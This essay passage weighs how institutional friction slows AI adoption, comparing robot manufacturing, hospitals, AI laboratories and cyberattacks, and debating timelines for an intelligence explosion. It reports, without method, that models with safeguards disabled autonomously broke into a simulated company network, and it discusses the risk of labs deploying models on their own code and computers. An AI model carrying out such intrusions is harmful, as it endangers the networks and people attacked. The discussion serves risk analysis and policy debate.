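Robot production could start on a large scale by using existing factories. Car makers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year. At 1.5 tonnes each, these contain as much material as nearly two billion 70-kilogram robots. Manufacturers have also changed products quickly in the past. Ford began building its Willow Run aircraft plant in 1941, and by 1944 it was producing about one bomber an hour.

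But Willow Run still took about three years to reach that rate, even with a wartime government's support. Car factories don't make nearly enough of the precise gears, motors and chips that robots need. Shulman himself says that in such feedback loops, any other necessary input will eventually become a bottleneck. The fast doublings can begin only once robots can do nearly all the work, including mining and repairs.

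Shulman's argument is a good reason to doubt that physical production must always grow at its historical pace, but a weaker reason to fear a robot economy within months of an intelligence explosion. People would probably see the factories going up, although in the "AI 2027" scenario the United States and China encourage the build-up, with special zones that exempt robot factories from many of the usual rules.

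### A hospital, a laboratory and a network

Whether friction slows a particular outcome depends on whether the slow step lies on the path to it.

A hospital that wants better diagnoses from AI is slowed by having to buy an approved product, connect it to patients' records, train staff and decide who answers for a mistake. Doctors can bypass some of this by consulting a chatbot on their own. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. But Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier.

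Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the surveys counted. Either way, a doctor who asks AI for a second opinion still makes the decision, so the hospital gets only part of the possible benefit. The hospital's caution also limits one kind of harm, because a faulty diagnostic system can't injure patients in hospitals that haven't installed it. Even oliviahelens, a critic, grants in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields.

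An AI laboratory that wants a better model avoids most of these steps. Its researchers invent the model, develop it and are the first to use it, and they don't need a regulator's approval to use it in their own research. Shulman expects the feedback loop to matter once AI raises researchers' productivity by 50 to 100 per cent, well before it can do everything they do.

The wider economy still affects the laboratory indirectly, because customers and investors pay for its chips. Disappointing sales could slow an intelligence explosion that needed more hardware, though not necessarily one driven by software improvements alone. Otherwise, the laboratory mainly has to wait for training runs to finish and for computing power to run experiments.

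Quick adoption doesn't guarantee a large gain either. Second Thoughts reported in the first half of 2026 that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research only 17 per cent as much as the scenario had predicted. By November the group thought progress was ahead of the scenario. Such a large change within months shows how unreliable the estimates are, but also that the effect can grow much faster than a hospital can reorganise.

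Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks come from deploying AI rather than developing it. But the two overlap in a laboratory. A company that lets a model write its code and run its experiments has deployed it, and has given it access to some of the most valuable computers in the world. Both sides accept part of this concern in their joint statement, where they agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

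The third case is an attack on a company's computer network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a December 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. An attacker with such a model doesn't need the victim to adopt anything. If the victim is slow to repair a weakness, the attacker has longer to exploit it.

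Attackers need some time to adopt new tools. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

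Friction therefore delayed the attackers, but apparently by months rather than decades. The agency added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Victims had left known problems unrepaired, and AI made finding them faster and cheaper.

### Whose time is it?

Friction may therefore delay the benefits of AI more than it delays some of the harms. A medical system needs the agreement of managers, doctors, insurers and regulators, any of whom can delay it, while an attacker doesn't need their agreement. Friction would delay other harms too, since job losses depend on employers adopting AI, and an AI that needed an army of robots would have to wait for factories to build them.

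Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and recover from them. Defenders can use AI too, and the joint statement argues that spreading it through the economy will help them learn how. There is some evidence for this. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that AI is helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. The official who described this progress still expected more attacks.

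Kokotajlo wants to delay superintelligence deliberately, telling Axios' *First look* (2026) in July 2026 that doing so "gives society more time to prepare". Rodriguez and Cox describe his group's plan, under which the United States and China would agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to provide much of that time without a treaty. But slow adoption elsewhere doesn't provide that time if the dangerous work happens inside a laboratory.

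For ordinary cyberattacks, defenders can get a head start if they get access to the best models first. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open models trailed the leading ones by six to ten months, and the gap later narrowed. Suppose a software company uses a leading model to find a flaw and issues a repair in month one, and attackers get an equally good open model in month six. A hospital that installs the repair by month three is safe from that flaw, but one that waits until month twelve is exposed for six months.

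Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that defenders can use AI as freely as attackers. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. A hospital can't let an AI rewrite its systems overnight, because a mistake could shut down equipment that patients need. It has good reason to test each repair first, as it does with a diagnostic system, but attackers don't have to wait for the tests to finish.
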